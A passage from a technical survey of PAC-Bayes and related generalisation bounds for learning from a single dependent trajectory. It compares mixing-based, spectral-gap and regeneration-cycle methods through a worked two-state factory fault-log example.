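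The drawback is a much stronger dependence on δ and on the posterior. In the factory example, V is at most 19/(4n) = 0.000475, and D = √20 ≈ 4.5 for a posterior concentrated on one classifier. With δ = 0.05, the limit on the gap is 0.44, compared with 0.075 from the exact exponential moment. With δ = 0.001, the limit on the gap is 3.1, while the exponential-moment limit rises only to about 0.10. In general, a posterior spread evenly over a fraction q of the prior has KL divergence ln(1/q), but D = 1/√q.

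Eringis, Leth and colleagues (2024), in *PAC-Bayesian Error Bound, via Rényi Divergence, for a Class of Linear Time-Invariant*, systems, apply this method to systems with hidden states, inputs, squared loss and sub-Gaussian noise. They call D the Rényi divergence. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, for every ρ,

E_ρ|R − r| ≤ D(ρ,μ) · (B_1/√(δn) + B_2/(n√δ)).

The constant B_1 depends on how strongly the system and the predictor amplify noise, and B_2 accounts for the predictor's initial state. Petreczky and colleagues later described this bound's dependence on δ as 1/δ, but the theorem has 1/√δ.

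For a fixed posterior, the bound shrinks like 1/√n, but a Gibbs posterior narrows as n grows. With λ = √n and d well-identified parameters, its width in each direction is of order n^(−1/4), so D grows like n^(d/8) and the bound stops shrinking at d = 4. In simulations with λ = √n, D levelled off, but Eringis and colleagues say this could be a numerical artefact. Their main simulation used λ = 0.0043, which leaves the posterior almost equal to the prior. For a model of a hair dryer, the bound was still several orders of magnitude above the gap after a million simulated observations.

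### Sub-Gaussian noise in linear systems

The Petreczky and colleagues preprint, from September 2026, returns to the KL divergence and gets a bound that shrinks to zero for unbounded signals. Each predictor is a linear recurrent network,

s_{t+1} = As_t + Bw_t, ŷ_t = Cs_t + Dw_t,

which starts from s_0 = 0. The vector w_t contains the inputs and, if the user wishes, the past labels. As in the bound for recurrent networks, the predictors must be stable and the data must come from a stable system of the same kind, but the independent noise that drives this system need only be sub-Gaussian. The preprint argues that mixing coefficients are difficult to estimate, while limits on a system's matrices and decay rate often follow from physical knowledge.

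The proof begins with bounded noise. Let c be the greatest possible length of a noise vector and L the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Let G be the greatest factor by which the system and a predictor together can turn noise into prediction error. Let H measure how long past noise continues to affect the errors, and T be the part of H that is due to the predictor's own memory. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, for every ρ,

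R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + (KL(ρ||μ) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λL²c²(G + 2H)²/n + LcT/n.

The last term accounts for the initial state, and the one before it comes from Rio's inequality. The preprint's theorem has G + 2H where Rio's inequality gives (G + 2H)², so the published constant is too small.

Unbounded noise requires three more steps:

1. Set every noise vector longer than a multiple of ln n to zero, and run a copy of the system on the truncated noise. The bounded theorem applies to the copy, with c of order ln n.
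2. Bound the exponential moment of the difference between the losses on the real and the truncated series. Sub-Gaussian noise rarely exceeds ln n, so this adds only terms of order λ/n and (ln n)/n to the bound.
3. Choose λ proportional to √n/ln n. The terms (KL(ρ||μ) + ln(1/δ))/λ and λc²/n are then both of order (ln n)/√n.

Squared loss is not Lipschitz, because its slope grows with the error. But with probability at least 1 − 2δ/3, every prediction error on the series stays below a level of order √(ln(n²/δ)). Clipping the squared loss at the square of that level makes it Lipschitz, with a constant of the same order as the level, and raises the rate to (ln n)^{3/2}/√n. At n = 10,000, the logarithmic factors are 9 for a Lipschitz loss and 28 for squared loss. For exactly normal noise, the eigenvalue calculation introduces no logarithm, apart from the effect of the initial state. The logarithms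 therefore come from truncation, which also covers noise without an exact formula.

The second step also involves a constant that contains exp(196g² + 3g), where g is at least the sub-Gaussian norm of the noise. For standard normal noise, this factor exceeds 10^229. A user can avoid this by dividing all signals by a large number, which makes the noise small and leaves the system linear. But the truncation level does not change with this rescaling, so it is then far above the actual noise.

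The preprint uses the same theorem to derive bounds for a single predictor drawn from the Gibbs posterior, for the posterior mean and for the most probable predictor. It also bounds the squared error of the estimated parameters at a rate of (ln n)^{r+1}/√n, where r is 0 for bounded noise, 1 for Lipschitz loss and 3/2 for squared loss. Bounds for specific algorithms achieve a rate of (ln n)/n, but they don't bound the generalisation gap.

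### How loose the constants are

The preprint tests the bound on a simulated system with three states, two inputs and two outputs. The predictors have two unknown parameters, each between 0.6 and 1.4. The posterior is uniform on a square of side 0.1, so KL(ρ||μ) = ln 64 ≈ 4.2. The table gives the 90th percentile of the gap over 40 simulated series of 64,000 observations, and the published bound. It also gives a sample size at which the bound is smaller than the gap seen with four observations.

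| Noise | Loss | Gap at n = 64,000 | Bound at n = 64,000 | n needed to get below the gap at n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Length of error | 0.0000066 | 0.0070 | 89,000 |
| Bounded | Squared error | 0.000000076 | 0.0040 | 140 million |
| Unbounded | Length of error | 0.00000076 | 4.35 | 69 billion |
| Unbounded | Squared error | 0.000000014 | 17.3 | 10^16 |

Petreczky and colleagues call a bound non-vacuous if it eventually falls below the gap at n = 4. Any bound that shrinks to zero passes this test, so passing is little evidence that a bound is useful. Comparing the bound with the size of the losses is more informative. With unbounded noise, prediction errors in this system practically never exceed 0.06, so a limit of 4.35 is vacuous. The noise is almost bounded, since it consists of coin flips of size 0.0125 or less plus a normal term 200 times smaller. At n = 1,000 the noise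 vectors are about 0.018 long, but the proof truncates them at 13.6, about 740 times higher.

The results are better for bounded data. Prediction errors cannot exceed 0.22, and the published limit on the gap at n = 1,000 is 0.056. Restoring the missing square raises that limit to about 0.19, and the corrected limit falls to about 0.024 at n = 64,000. The bound on the parameters is still vacuous. At n = 64,000 it limits the squared parameter error to 63, although no point in the parameter set has a squared error above 0.32.

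### Likelihoods of Markov chains

For one unbounded loss, the negative log-likelihood, the exponential moment has a known value for any kind of dependence. Let p_θ be the probability that model θ gives to the whole trajectory and p_0 the true probability. For 0 < α < 1, the Rényi divergence D_α(θ) between the two path distributions satisfies

E[(p_θ/p_0)^α] = exp(−(1 − α)D_α(θ))

by definition. The change of measure and Markov's inequality then give, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every ρ,

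(1 − α) · E_ρ D_α ≤ α · E_ρ ln(p_0/p_θ) + KL(ρ||μ) + ln(1/δ).

The Gibbs posterior minimises the right side. Statisticians here call it a tempered posterior because it raises the likelihood to the power α. *PAC-Bayes bounds on variational tempered posteriors for Markov models* (Banerjee, Rao and Honnappa, 2021) studies simpler approximations to it for Markov chains with observed states. The proofs use mixing or ergodicity only to control the random log-likelihood ratio on the right. In a regular model with d parameters, this kind of argument gives a divergence per step of order d(ln n)/n.

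Suppose the factory considers 20 possible switching probabilities, one of which is the true value of 0.05, and chooses the one with the highest likelihood. The log-likelihood ratio is then at most zero, and with α = 1/2 and δ = 0.05 the divergence over the whole path is at most 12. For n = 10,000 this puts the chosen value between 0.036 and 0.066. This bound holds only if the factory's log comes from a two-state chain, and it applies to the estimated switching probability rather than the error of an alarm classifier.

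## Estimating the strength of dependence from the same trajectory

The likelihood argument needs no mixing constant, but most bounds on a classifier's error contain one, and a wrong value can make the bound invalid or too loose. The delay argument limits the gap to 0.115 if the user assumes that the machine switches with probability 0.05. If the real probability is 0.002, the silent classifier's gap exceeds that limit in about 15% of logs, more than the 5% allowed by δ = 0.05. If successive labels are independent, the limit is valid but almost seven times as large as the 0.017 from Catoni's bound.

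The user could estimate the strength of dependence from the trajectory itself instead of guessing it. The estimate needs a confidence interval, because the bound holds only if the true dependence is no stronger than the value the user puts in.

### Counting transitions in a finite chain

A long log from a Markov chain with few states contains many examples of each transition. For a two-state chain, let s be the sum of the probabilities of switching from normal to faulty and back. The eigenvalues are 1 and 1 − s, so the pseudo-spectral gap is γ_ps = 1 − (1 − s)². A typical factory log of 10,000 steps visits each state about 5,000 times, and counting the switches gives s ≈ 0.1 with a standard error of 0.0044. By a normal approximation, s is above 0.0915 with 97.5% confidence, which puts γ_ps above about 0.175, compared with its true value of 0.19.

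With more states, estimation is limited by the rarest one, because a log contains no transitions from a state it never visits. *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2017) shows that, for a reversible chain, a path of about 1/(γ_*π_*) steps, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to estimate γ_* to within a constant factor. Here γ_* is the gap between 1 and the largest absolute value among the other eigenvalues, and π_* is the stationary probability of the rarest state. Ignoring the logarithmic factors, this is 20 steps for the factory chain and 1,000 for the machine that is faulty 1% of the time.

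Such a theorem does not immediately give a usable interval, because the interval's width depends on γ_* and π_*, which the user is trying to learn. *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (2015), an earlier paper on the same problem, addresses this circularity by constructing intervals for both numbers from the observed transitions alone, then combining these intervals with the theorem. Hsu and colleagues' interval for the mixing time requires knowing only that the chain is reversible and has a finite state space, and its width shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

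*Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains* (2019) drops the reversibility assumption and gives intervals for γ_ps. It estimates the transition matrix, divides the gap of (P*)^k P^k by k for each k up to some limit K, and keeps the largest result. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2022), in *Improved Estimation of Relaxation Time in Non-reversible Markov Chains*, narrow the intervals and prove that the necessary path length is of order 1/(γ_ps π_*), again up to logarithms, and that no method can do substantially better on every chain. *Empirical and Instance-Dependent Estimation of Markov Chain and Mixing Time* (2019) instead measures how much closer the distributions from two starting states come within a few steps, and obtains intervals that are simpler and much narrower than the first paper's intervals for γ_ps.

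### Mixing coefficients without intervals

For processes that are not Markov chains, Khaleghi and Lugosi (2021), in *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process*, estimate the sums of the mixing coefficients, α(1) + α(2) + ... and β(1) + β(2) + ..., from one path. They assume only that the process is stationary and ergodic. As the path grows, each estimate converges to the true sum with probability one, or goes to infinity if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, they can also estimate the individual coefficients. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish had earlier proposed estimators of β, but Khaleghi and Lugosi report that they could not verify some of the main claims in that work, and their own work does not build on it.

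They left open how to estimate the φ-coefficients, because φ conditions on single past events, which can be arbitrarily rare. Yao (2026), in *Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended ℓ₁-Sum of φ-Mixing Coefficients*, solves the problem for the sum. The estimator divides the range of the observations into 2^c cells and compares conditional with unconditional frequencies for all events made up of these cells. It ignores conditioning events that occur in less than a fraction 2^(−c) of the trajectory. The level c rises very slowly with n, which keeps the remaining frequencies reliable.

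These theorems are about infinitely long paths. At level c = 2, Yao's proof covers blocks of up to six observations with four cells per observation, which gives 4,096 cells and 2^4096 events. The proof applies Chebyshev's inequality to each event and takes a union bound over all of them. Since each failure probability shrinks only like 1/n, no practical log is long enough for this to work. At level 1 the estimate has a single term, which compares neighbouring observations. For the factory labels, coded as ±1/2, that term is about 0.45, while the true sum is 4.5.

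Neither paper gives a convergence rate or a confidence interval, and no estimator can have either without further assumptions about the process. Karagulyan and Alquier point out that such estimates therefore cannot make a PAC-Bayes bound empirical, so they turn to Markov chains.

### A PAC-Bayes bound with the pseudo-spectral gap

Their starting point is Paulin's Bernstein inequality for a stationary Markov chain with γ_ps > 0. If the loss of θ has variance V under the stationary distribution, then for 0 < λ < nγ_ps/10

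ln E[exp(λ(R(θ) − r(θ)))] ≤ 2λ²V(1 + 1/(nγ_ps))/(nγ_ps − 10λ).

Karagulyan and Alquier use V ≤ c² and follow Catoni's proof. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every ρ,

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + 2λc²(1 + 1/(nγ_ps))/(nγ_ps − 10λ) + (KL(ρ||μ) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

(Their λ is this one divided by γ_ps.) They assume that the inputs form the chain and that each label depends only on the current input. In the factory, the labels form the chain and the sensor readings depend on them. The theorem still covers the factory log because the proof treats input and label as a pair, and a lemma shows that the pair has the same γ_ps as the chain.

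For n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and a posterior concentrated on one of the 20 classifiers, the best λ is about 54. The two added terms are then 0.079 and 0.111, so the bound on the gap is 0.19. A simplified version for the classifier with the lowest training risk among M candidates has the leading term c√(8 ln(M/δ)/(nγ_ps)) and gives 0.193 with its correction factors.

The delay argument gave 0.115, and the exact exponential moment gave 0.075. Much of the difference comes from the bound V ≤ c², which is loose because the variance of a loss between 0 and c is at most c²/4. Using c²/4 instead lowers the limit from 0.19 to 0.11. Karagulyan and Alquier write that their variance bound can be poor and that an empirical one would be extremely useful.

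They also call nγ_ps an effective sample size, which for the factory would be 1,900. This scales correctly, since doubling γ_ps helps as much as doubling n. But it is too high as a count of independent observations, because the log is equivalent to about 526 of them, and the published bound is only as tight as Catoni's bound with 83.

### Putting the estimate into the bound

In the two-state case, half of δ goes to the interval for γ_ps and half to the PAC-Bayes bound, so ln 400 becomes ln(20/0.025) = ln 800. Together with γ_ps ≥ 0.175, this raises the limit from 0.19 to 0.21, or from 0.11 to 0.13 with the smaller variance. The best λ depends on the unknown γ_ps but not on the data, so the bound holds at that λ without a grid.

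For a general finite chain, Karagulyan and Alquier replace 1/γ_ps with (1 + ε)/γ̂, where γ̂ is the estimate from the 2019 procedure. The bound fails with probability at most δ + α, where α is the probability that γ̂ has a relative error above ε. Their limit on α is a multiple of

exp(−nε²γ_ps²π_* · min(γ_ps, 1/C(P))),

where C(P) grows with the ratio between the largest and smallest stationary probabilities. For fixed ε, α goes to zero as the log grows. But the formula contains γ_ps, π_* and an unspecified constant, so a user with one log can calculate the limit on the risk but not the confidence that goes with it.

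The corollary also requires n ≥ γ_ps^(−1/a), for some a between 0 and 1 that the user fixes. With a = 0.1, the value in the paper's experiments, the factory chain would need about 16 million steps. The condition is used only to replace the small correction 1/(nγ_ps) with n^(a−1), and a = 0.2 reduces the requirement to about 4,000 steps while barely loosening the bound. The user still has to assume that the chain is not extremely slow compared with the length of the log.

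A chain with infinitely many states has no smallest stationary probability above zero, so the finite-state method fails, and Karagulyan and Alquier recall that estimating γ_ps is then impossible without strong restrictions on the chain. They work out one such restriction, the Gaussian autoregression with unknown coefficient a and noise variance 1. Its stationary variance is 1/(1 − a²) = 1/γ_ps, so the reciprocal of the average squared observation estimates the gap. With probability at least 1 − δ, the relative error is at most

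(24/γ_ps^{3/2}) · √((9 + 4 ln(1/δ))/n).

For a = 0.9, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this allows an error of 1,330%, although the estimate's actual standard error is about 4%. Guaranteeing an error of at most 50% takes about seven million observations.

In an appendix, they derive a second empirical bound by bounding the φ-coefficients of a finite chain in terms of γ_ps and π_* and then applying Rio's inequality. For the factory, Rio's inequality gives 0.17 with the exact φ-coefficients and 0.41 with their upper bounds.

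### Simulations with 4 to 100 states

Karagulyan and Alquier tested the first bound on binary classification, using chains with 4, 10, 20, 50 and 100 states, trajectories of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and one threshold classifier per state. Each transition matrix was a mixture tP + (1 − t)Q, with t going from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.05. The observations are independent under Q, while under P the chain gets stuck in two of its states, which it leaves with probabilities 0.01 and 0.001 per step, so γ_ps is close to zero.

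The estimate γ̂ was poor on the shortest logs and good on the longest, and it was worse when γ_ps was small. On short logs the empirical bound differed visibly from the one with the true γ_ps, but both were vacuous. This is expected from the formula, which with 20 classifiers and δ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 2.2 for n = 10 and 0.69 for n = 100 even on independent data. On longer logs the two bounds were nearly the same and informative, except for the slowest chains. Most of the plots show a single trajectory per setting. For 100 states and 1,000 steps, the experimenters also averaged the squared error of γ̂ over 100 trajectories and found the same pattern.

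These chains are harder to estimate than you would expect from their number of states. With 20 states, the stickiest state has 89% of the stationary probability, while each of the 16 rarest is visited about once in 1,100 steps. An estimator that does well at n = 10,000 does so with about nine visits to each of those rare states.

The agreement between the two curves does not establish the stated confidence level, because the experiments set ε = 0.1/n^{1/3}, which is 0.0046 for n = 10,000. On the factory log the relative standard error of γ̂ is about 4%, so γ̂ exceeds γ_ps by more than a fraction ε in about 46% of logs. The corollary would then guarantee a confidence of about 49% instead of 95%. The bound would rarely fail in practice, because at 0.19 it is so loose that a 4% error in the estimate of γ_ps hardly matters, but Paulin's constants provide that protection, not the interval.

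### Cutting the log where the process starts afresh

Banerjee and Alquier (2026), in *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence*, avoid estimating a mixing constant. They assume that the process has regeneration times, at which it starts afresh independently of its past. The regeneration cycles between these times are then independent and have the same distribution, however strong the dependence is within a cycle. In a Markov chain with finitely or countably many states, every visit to one chosen state is a regeneration time. In the factory log, a cycle can run from one normal reading to the next. Its length is 1 with probability 0.95, and otherwise it contains a whole run of faulty readings.

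Let Δ_j be the length of cycle j and L_j(θ) the sum of the losses in it. The true risk is the long-run average loss, E[L_j(θ)]/E[Δ_j]. The proof applies the exponential-moment argument to cycles instead of single observations:

1. Form the difference Δ_jR(θ) − L_j(θ). It has mean zero and absolute value at most Δ_j. A long cycle can make it very large even though each loss lies between 0 and 1.
2. Choose a level u in advance and set the difference to zero for cycles longer than u. This can shift its mean, but by no more than b(u), the expected value of Δ_j counted only when Δ_j > u.
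3. Let ξ_j be the truncated difference and s a number below 1/u. Multiply the factors (1 + sξ_j)/(1 + s·b(u)) from one cycle to the next. The product is a supermartingale that starts at 1.
4. Stop at the first cycle that ends after time n, average over the prior, and apply Markov's inequality and the Donsker–Varadhan formula.

The stopping rule in the last step is necessary because the number of cycles in a log of fixed length is random. Let D be the total length of the completed cycles, r_c the average loss over them, M their number plus one, and T the total length of those longer than u. With s = λ/n and q(x) = −ln(1 − x) − x, which is close to x²/2 for small x, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every ρ,

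R(ρ) ≤ r_c(ρ) + T/D + (n/(λD)) · (KL(ρ||μ) + ln(1/δ) + Σ q(λΔ_j/n) − ln(1 − λu/n) + M ln(1 + λb(u)/n)).

The sum covers the completed cycles of length at most u and replaces the mixing constant. A log with long cycles has a large sum and therefore a wide bound. The user can compute everything on the right side except b(u) from the log.

For the factory, the best truncation level is about u = 120, which gives a bound of about 0.22 on the gap in a typical log. The estimated γ_ps gives a similar bound, 0.21, although the two methods share little beyond the change of measure. The bound is loose partly because the method bounds each cycle's difference by the cycle's length. For the silent classifier, the difference is 1 − Δ_j/2, which in absolute value is about half the length for a long cycle.

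### The term nobody can observe

How much b(u) matters depends on how often very long cycles occur. If the probability of a cycle longer than t shrinks exponentially, a level u of order ln n makes b(u) of order (ln n)/n, which is negligible compared with the main term, of order 1/√n. If the probability shrinks like t^(−a) with a > 2, b(u) is still of smaller order than the main term. For a = 2, it is smaller only by a logarithmic factor. For a between 1 and 2, it can be as large as the rest of the bound, and the whole bound shrinks only like n^(−(a−1)/a).

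These results concern large n. If the tail is exponential, Banerjee and Alquier suggest u = (ln n)², rounded up, which can be chosen without knowing anything more about the tail. For n = 10,000 this gives u = 85, and on average three or four cycles in the factory log are longer than that. The term b(u) contributes 0.035 of the total limit of 0.25, so leaving it out would understate the bound by a seventh.

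Omitting the term is riskier when something is missing from the log. Suppose the machine switches with probability 0.0001 per step. About 18% of logs with 10,000 steps then contain no fault. In those logs, every cycle has length 1, and the observable part of the bound limits the silent classifier's risk to 0.12, although its true risk is 0.5. The omitted term is about 1.0, so the full bound is correct but vacuous.

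The method does cover processes that most of the others handle poorly. The machine that fixes the length of each run in advance has γ_ps = 0, and blocking with its β-coefficients left at most 14 blocks out of 10,000 observations. But the process starts afresh at each new normal run, and these starts can be seen in the labels. A cycle consists of a normal run and the faulty run after it. Its mean length is 3.3, and the tail of its length distribution shrinks like t^(−2). With u = √n = 100, the bound on the gap is about 0.15 if the tail is known, and the general rate is √((ln n)/n) instead of the n^(−1/4) from blocking. The mixing conditions do poorly because a few states predict the distant future, whereas a rare long run affects the cycle argument only through its own length.

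### Learning without a mixing constant

Choosing a posterior is easier than certifying its risk, because b(u) is the same for all posteriors. For fixed λ, minimising the bound over ρ gives the Gibbs posterior

ρ_λ(θ) proportional to μ(θ)exp(−(λ/n) · Σ L_j(θ)),

with the sum over completed cycles. Banerjee and Alquier then choose λ from a grid by minimising the observable part of the bound plus a small penalty for the size of the grid. In the bound of Karagulyan and Alquier, by comparison, the best λ depends on the estimated gap.

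If the tails are exponential and the prior gives probability at least of order ε^d to the predictors within ε of the best risk, the expected risk of the selected posterior provably exceeds the best risk by at most order √(d(ln n)/n), the usual rate for independent data. The procedure does not use d or the tail constants.

The grid allows only small values of λ at moderate sample sizes. For n = 10,000 its largest λ is n/(2u) ≈ 59, while the best value for the factory chain with known p was 159. At λ = 59, a classifier whose training risk is one percentage point higher than another's still gets 55% of the other's weight.

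Banerjee and Alquier also prove a central limit theorem in which the variance is estimated from the log. The estimate is the sum of (L_j − Δ_j r_c)² over completed cycles, divided by D. For the silent classifier on the factory chain, this estimate approaches 19/4, the variance factor computed earlier from the correlations. With δ/20 for each classifier, the normal approximation limits the gap to 0.061. This limit is tighter than any guarantee above and uses only observable numbers, but it holds only in the limit of long logs.

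### Mean cycle length and the √(m/n) rate

Let m be the mean cycle length. Banerjee and Alquier show that the best achievable error in estimating a risk from one path is of order √(m/n), and conclude that the effective number of independent observations is of order n/m. This would give about 5,000 effective observations for the factory chain, where m = 2, but the actual number is about 526.

The error on the factory log depends on the mean squared cycle length divided by the mean cycle length, E[Δ_j²]/m. Cycles have length 1 with probability 0.95, and the other 5% average 21 steps. This gives m = 2, and E[Δ_j²] = 42, so the ratio is 21. Dependence multiplies the variance of the silent classifier's training risk by 19, which is close to this ratio. The ratio also appears in the leading term of their bound on the expected size of the gap, 2√((1 + ln 2) · E[Δ_j²]/(mn)), which is 0.12 for the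 factory.

The minimax theorem is consistent with this because it compares processes whose cycle lengths have a similar spread. It assumes that E[Δ_j^(2+ε)] ≤ C · m^(2+ε) for some ε > 0 and a fixed C. For cycles of equal length, C = 1 and the ratio E[Δ_j²]/m is m. For the factory, E[Δ_j²] is 10.5 times m², so C must be at least 10.5, and the ratio of 21 is 10.5 times the mean of 2. The rate √(m/n) describes how the error changes with m when C is fixed, and the constant in front of it depends on C. With δ = 0.05 and C = 10.5, that constant is above 10,000 and the theorem requires more than 20,000 observations, so it gives no useful numerical bound for this log.

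The mean cycle length depends on the choice of regeneration times as well as on the process. Suppose the engineer starts a new cycle only when the machine breaks down after running normally. These are also regeneration times, but the mean cycle length is now 40 instead of 2, although the log and the classifiers' errors are the same. The spread is smaller relative to the mean, with E[Δ_j²] about 1.5 times m², and the ratio E[Δ_j²]/m is 59. The first definition is better for the engineer because its lower ratio makes the sum in the bound smaller.

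The lower bound on the achievable error comes from a family of processes in which every cycle lasts exactly m steps and one coin toss sets the loss for the whole cycle. A path of n steps contains about k = n/m tosses. If the coin's probability of heads is either 1/2 + 1/(16√k) or 1/2 − 1/(16√k), k tosses are too few to tell the two cases apart reliably. Any estimator is therefore off by at least 1/(16√k) with probability at least 3/8 in one of the two cases. Knowing m and C in advance would not improve this order.

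### Seeing the regeneration times

The cycle method needs independent cycles with a finite mean length, losses with known bounds, and a log from which the start of each cycle can be identified. It does not need a Markov chain, a finite state space or a stationary start. Banerjee and Alquier illustrate it with a queue in which a customer arrives in each time slot with probability p < 1/2 and every service takes two slots. The queue length is not a Markov chain, because the length alone does not determine whether the current customer has one or two slots left. But the system starts afresh whenever the queue is empty, which is easy to observe. For p = 0.25, the mean cycle length is 1.5 and the ratio E[Δ_j²]/m is 3. For p = 0.45, close to the server's capacity, the mean rises only to 5.5, but the ratio rises to 91.

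The factory log qualifies because the labels record the machine's state. A log of sensor readings alone would not qualify if normal and faulty machines can produce the same reading. In the Gaussian autoregression, no exact value ever recurs. For such chains, a construction called Nummelin splitting creates regeneration times artificially. Suppose that from every point of some region S, the next value has probability at least ε_S of coming from one common distribution. Whenever the chain is in S, a coin that lands heads with probability ε_S decides whether the next value comes from the common distribution, and each head is a regeneration time. The user has to know S and ε_S, which is again information about the process. Banerjee and Alquier refer to an existing procedure for estimating S.

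The gap method, by contrast, requires a stationary Markov chain whose state the user observes, but no regeneration times. Banerjee and Alquier cite a 2026 preprint by Karagulyan, Kasprzak and Alquier that estimates γ_ps for chains on compact continuous state spaces. They note that the preprint's confidence level is correct only asymptotically, as is that of their own bound without b(u).

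## What one trajectory cannot guarantee

Without some assumption about how fast the process moves between its states, no upper bound on the marginal risk R can be both valid and informative. A two-state chain is enough to prove this.

### A log without a single fault

Suppose the factory machine switches with an unknown probability p between 0 and 1. For every such p the chain is ergodic, and the silent classifier, which never raises the alarm, has risk 1/2. The log starts in the normal state with probability 1/2 and then stays there with probability 1 − p at each step, so

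P(no fault in n steps) = (1 − p)^(n−1)/2.

For n = 10,000 and a switching probability of one in a million, this is 0.495. The silent classifier has training risk 0 on all these logs.

Suppose a formula computes an upper bound on the silent classifier's risk from the log alone, and the bound holds with 95% confidence for every p. For a log of n normal readings, the formula gives the same number b whatever p is. If b is below 1/2, the bound is wrong whenever this log occurs, so it fails with probability at least (1 − p)^(n−1)/2. For p below about 2.3/n, this exceeds 0.05, which contradicts the guarantee, so b must be at least 1/2. The same argument works for every n and every δ below 1/2. It also covers PAC-Bayes bounds, because a bound that holds for all posteriors holds for the one concentrated on the silent classifier.

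The result gets worse if the machine can break and recover with different probabilities. If a machine is normal only 6% of the time and changes state extremely rarely, almost 6% of its logs are fault-free, while the silent classifier's risk is 0.94. The same argument works for any normal fraction above 5%, so a 95% guarantee for all ergodic two-state chains must allow a risk of at least 0.95 after a fault-free log of any length.

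Assuming a minimum switching speed removes the contradiction. If the engineer knows that the machine switches with probability 0.05 or more at each step, a fault-free log of 46 steps has probability below 5%, so a 95% guarantee is allowed to fail on it. The martingale bound needs no such assumption, because it limits only the average conditional risk.

### Regimes missing from the log

If the machine has only two states, the engineer can estimate its speed from the log, because a log with 500 switches rules out a very small p. But the engineer cannot confirm from the log that it has only two states.

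Suppose there is a third state, "worn out", which the machine enters and leaves with probability q per step. In the long run it spends half its time there. If q is tiny, about half of all logs never reach the third state, and those logs look like logs from the original chain with p = 0.05. A classifier that errs 12% of the time in the first two states and always in the third has a true risk of 0.56. By the same argument as before, a 95% guarantee for all ergodic three-state chains must give a bound of at least 0.56 on nine out of ten logs from the original chain, even though these logs contain hundreds of switches. On the same logs, a valid confidence interval for the pseudo-spectral gap would have to include values near zero.

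A mixing assumption limits how much an unseen regime can matter. Suppose the φ-coefficients are at most 0.9^k/2, as in the factory chain, and consider a regime with 2.5% of the stationary probability. Whatever the process has done so far, it will be in that regime 36 steps later with probability at least 0.0137. A log of 10,000 steps contains 278 readings spaced 36 steps apart, so it misses the regime with probability at most about 2%. A larger regime is less likely to be missed, and a smaller one adds at most 0.025 to the risk when losses lie between 0 and 1.

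Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues (2020), in *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data*, turned the missing-state argument into a lower bound for every learning algorithm. As in Poudel's argument about unseen crises, two problems differ only where the log may have no data. The label of a chain's second state is +1 in one regression problem and −1 in the other, apart from noise. If that state has stationary probability w and the chain leaves the first state with probability h, then on at least one of the problems the expected excess risk is at least

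w(1 − w)(1 − h)^(n−1).

Suppose a machine is faulty 1% of the time and, while working, develops a fault with probability 0.001 at each step. Its mixing time is only 14 steps, but 36% of logs with 1,000 steps contain no fault. The time needed to learn about a state is roughly the mixing time divided by the state's stationary probability, which is about 1,400 steps for the faulty state.

Learning can require many observations when some events are rare, even if mixing is as fast as possible. *Learning Finite-Memory Binary Sources* (2026) studies sequences of bits in which the probability of the next bit depends on the last d bits and always lies within ε of 1/2. The hardest cases are close to a memoryless sequence, which mixes in exactly d steps. The rarest window of d bits has probability (1/2 − ε)^d, and the number of observations needed to learn the whole rule grows as the reciprocal of this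 probability. For d = 20 and ε = 0.1, it is on the order of 90 million observations.

This penalty comes from wanting to know the rule after every window. A bound on the average risk doesn't require that knowledge, because a rare window adds little to the average. Catoni's bound for independent data applies with the full n when the sequence is memoryless and the predictor uses only the present observation.

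### Dependence that costs nothing

For the silent classifier, 10,000 readings of the factory log estimate the risk about as precisely as 526 independent readings would. The label-repeating predictor, which forecasts the last label it saw, has no such loss of precision on the same log. It errs exactly when the machine switches, and the switches are independent events with probability p. After the first step, its errors are therefore independent even though the labels are strongly dependent. Its training risk has variance p(1 − p)/n, which gets smaller as the machine switches less often. At n = 10,000, the standard deviation is 0.0022 for p = 0.05 and 0.0007 for p = 0.005.

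The same contrast appears in least squares. Let x_t be +1 when the machine is normal and −1 when it is faulty, and predict a label y_t by θx_t under squared loss. Suppose first that y_t is always 1. The best θ is then 0, the long-run share of normal steps minus that of faulty steps. Least squares estimates it by the average of the x_t, whose variance is 19/n, so the excess risk is 19 times what independent data would give. This is the d = 1 case of a construction by Bresler and colleagues. They use it to prove that, when the noise may depend on the input, every algorithm has an excess risk of at least order τσ²d/n on some chain, where τ is the mixing time, σ² the noise variance and d the number of coefficients. Using only one observation in every few mixing times achieves this rate up to logarithms.

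Now let y_t = θ*x_t + ξ_t, where the noise ξ_t is independent of everything else and has variance σ². The error of the least-squares estimate is the average of the products x_tξ_t, which are uncorrelated because each contains its own independent noise term. The variance of the error is σ²/n for every switching probability, so the dependence does not affect it.

It reappears if the informative inputs are sometimes absent. Let x_t be 1 when the machine is faulty and 0 when it is normal. Only the faulty steps then carry information about θ*, and their number varies from log to log. The excess risk is approximately

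(σ²/n)(1 + 19/n).

The factor of 19 has moved from the main term to a correction of 0.2% at n = 10,000. The correction matters more on a short log, and the estimate is undefined on a log without faults. The burn-in is the number of observations needed before such effects become negligible. Bresler and colleagues show that, with independent noise, an algorithm can achieve the rate σ²d/n, without a mixing factor, after a burn-in. Their missing-state bound shows that some burn-in is unavoidable. The rate also depends on the algorithm, since ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size is still worse by a factor of τ on some chains with independent noise.

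### The burn-in for general regression

Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, extended this from linear predictors to general sets of functions. They assume that y_t = f*(x_t) + W_t, that the true function f* belongs to the set, and that the noise W_t has mean zero given the past and the current input. The least-squares estimate f̂ has the smallest training risk in the set, so its squared errors satisfy

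Σ (f̂(x_t) − f*(x_t))² ≤ 2 Σ W_t(f̂(x_t) − f*(x_t)).

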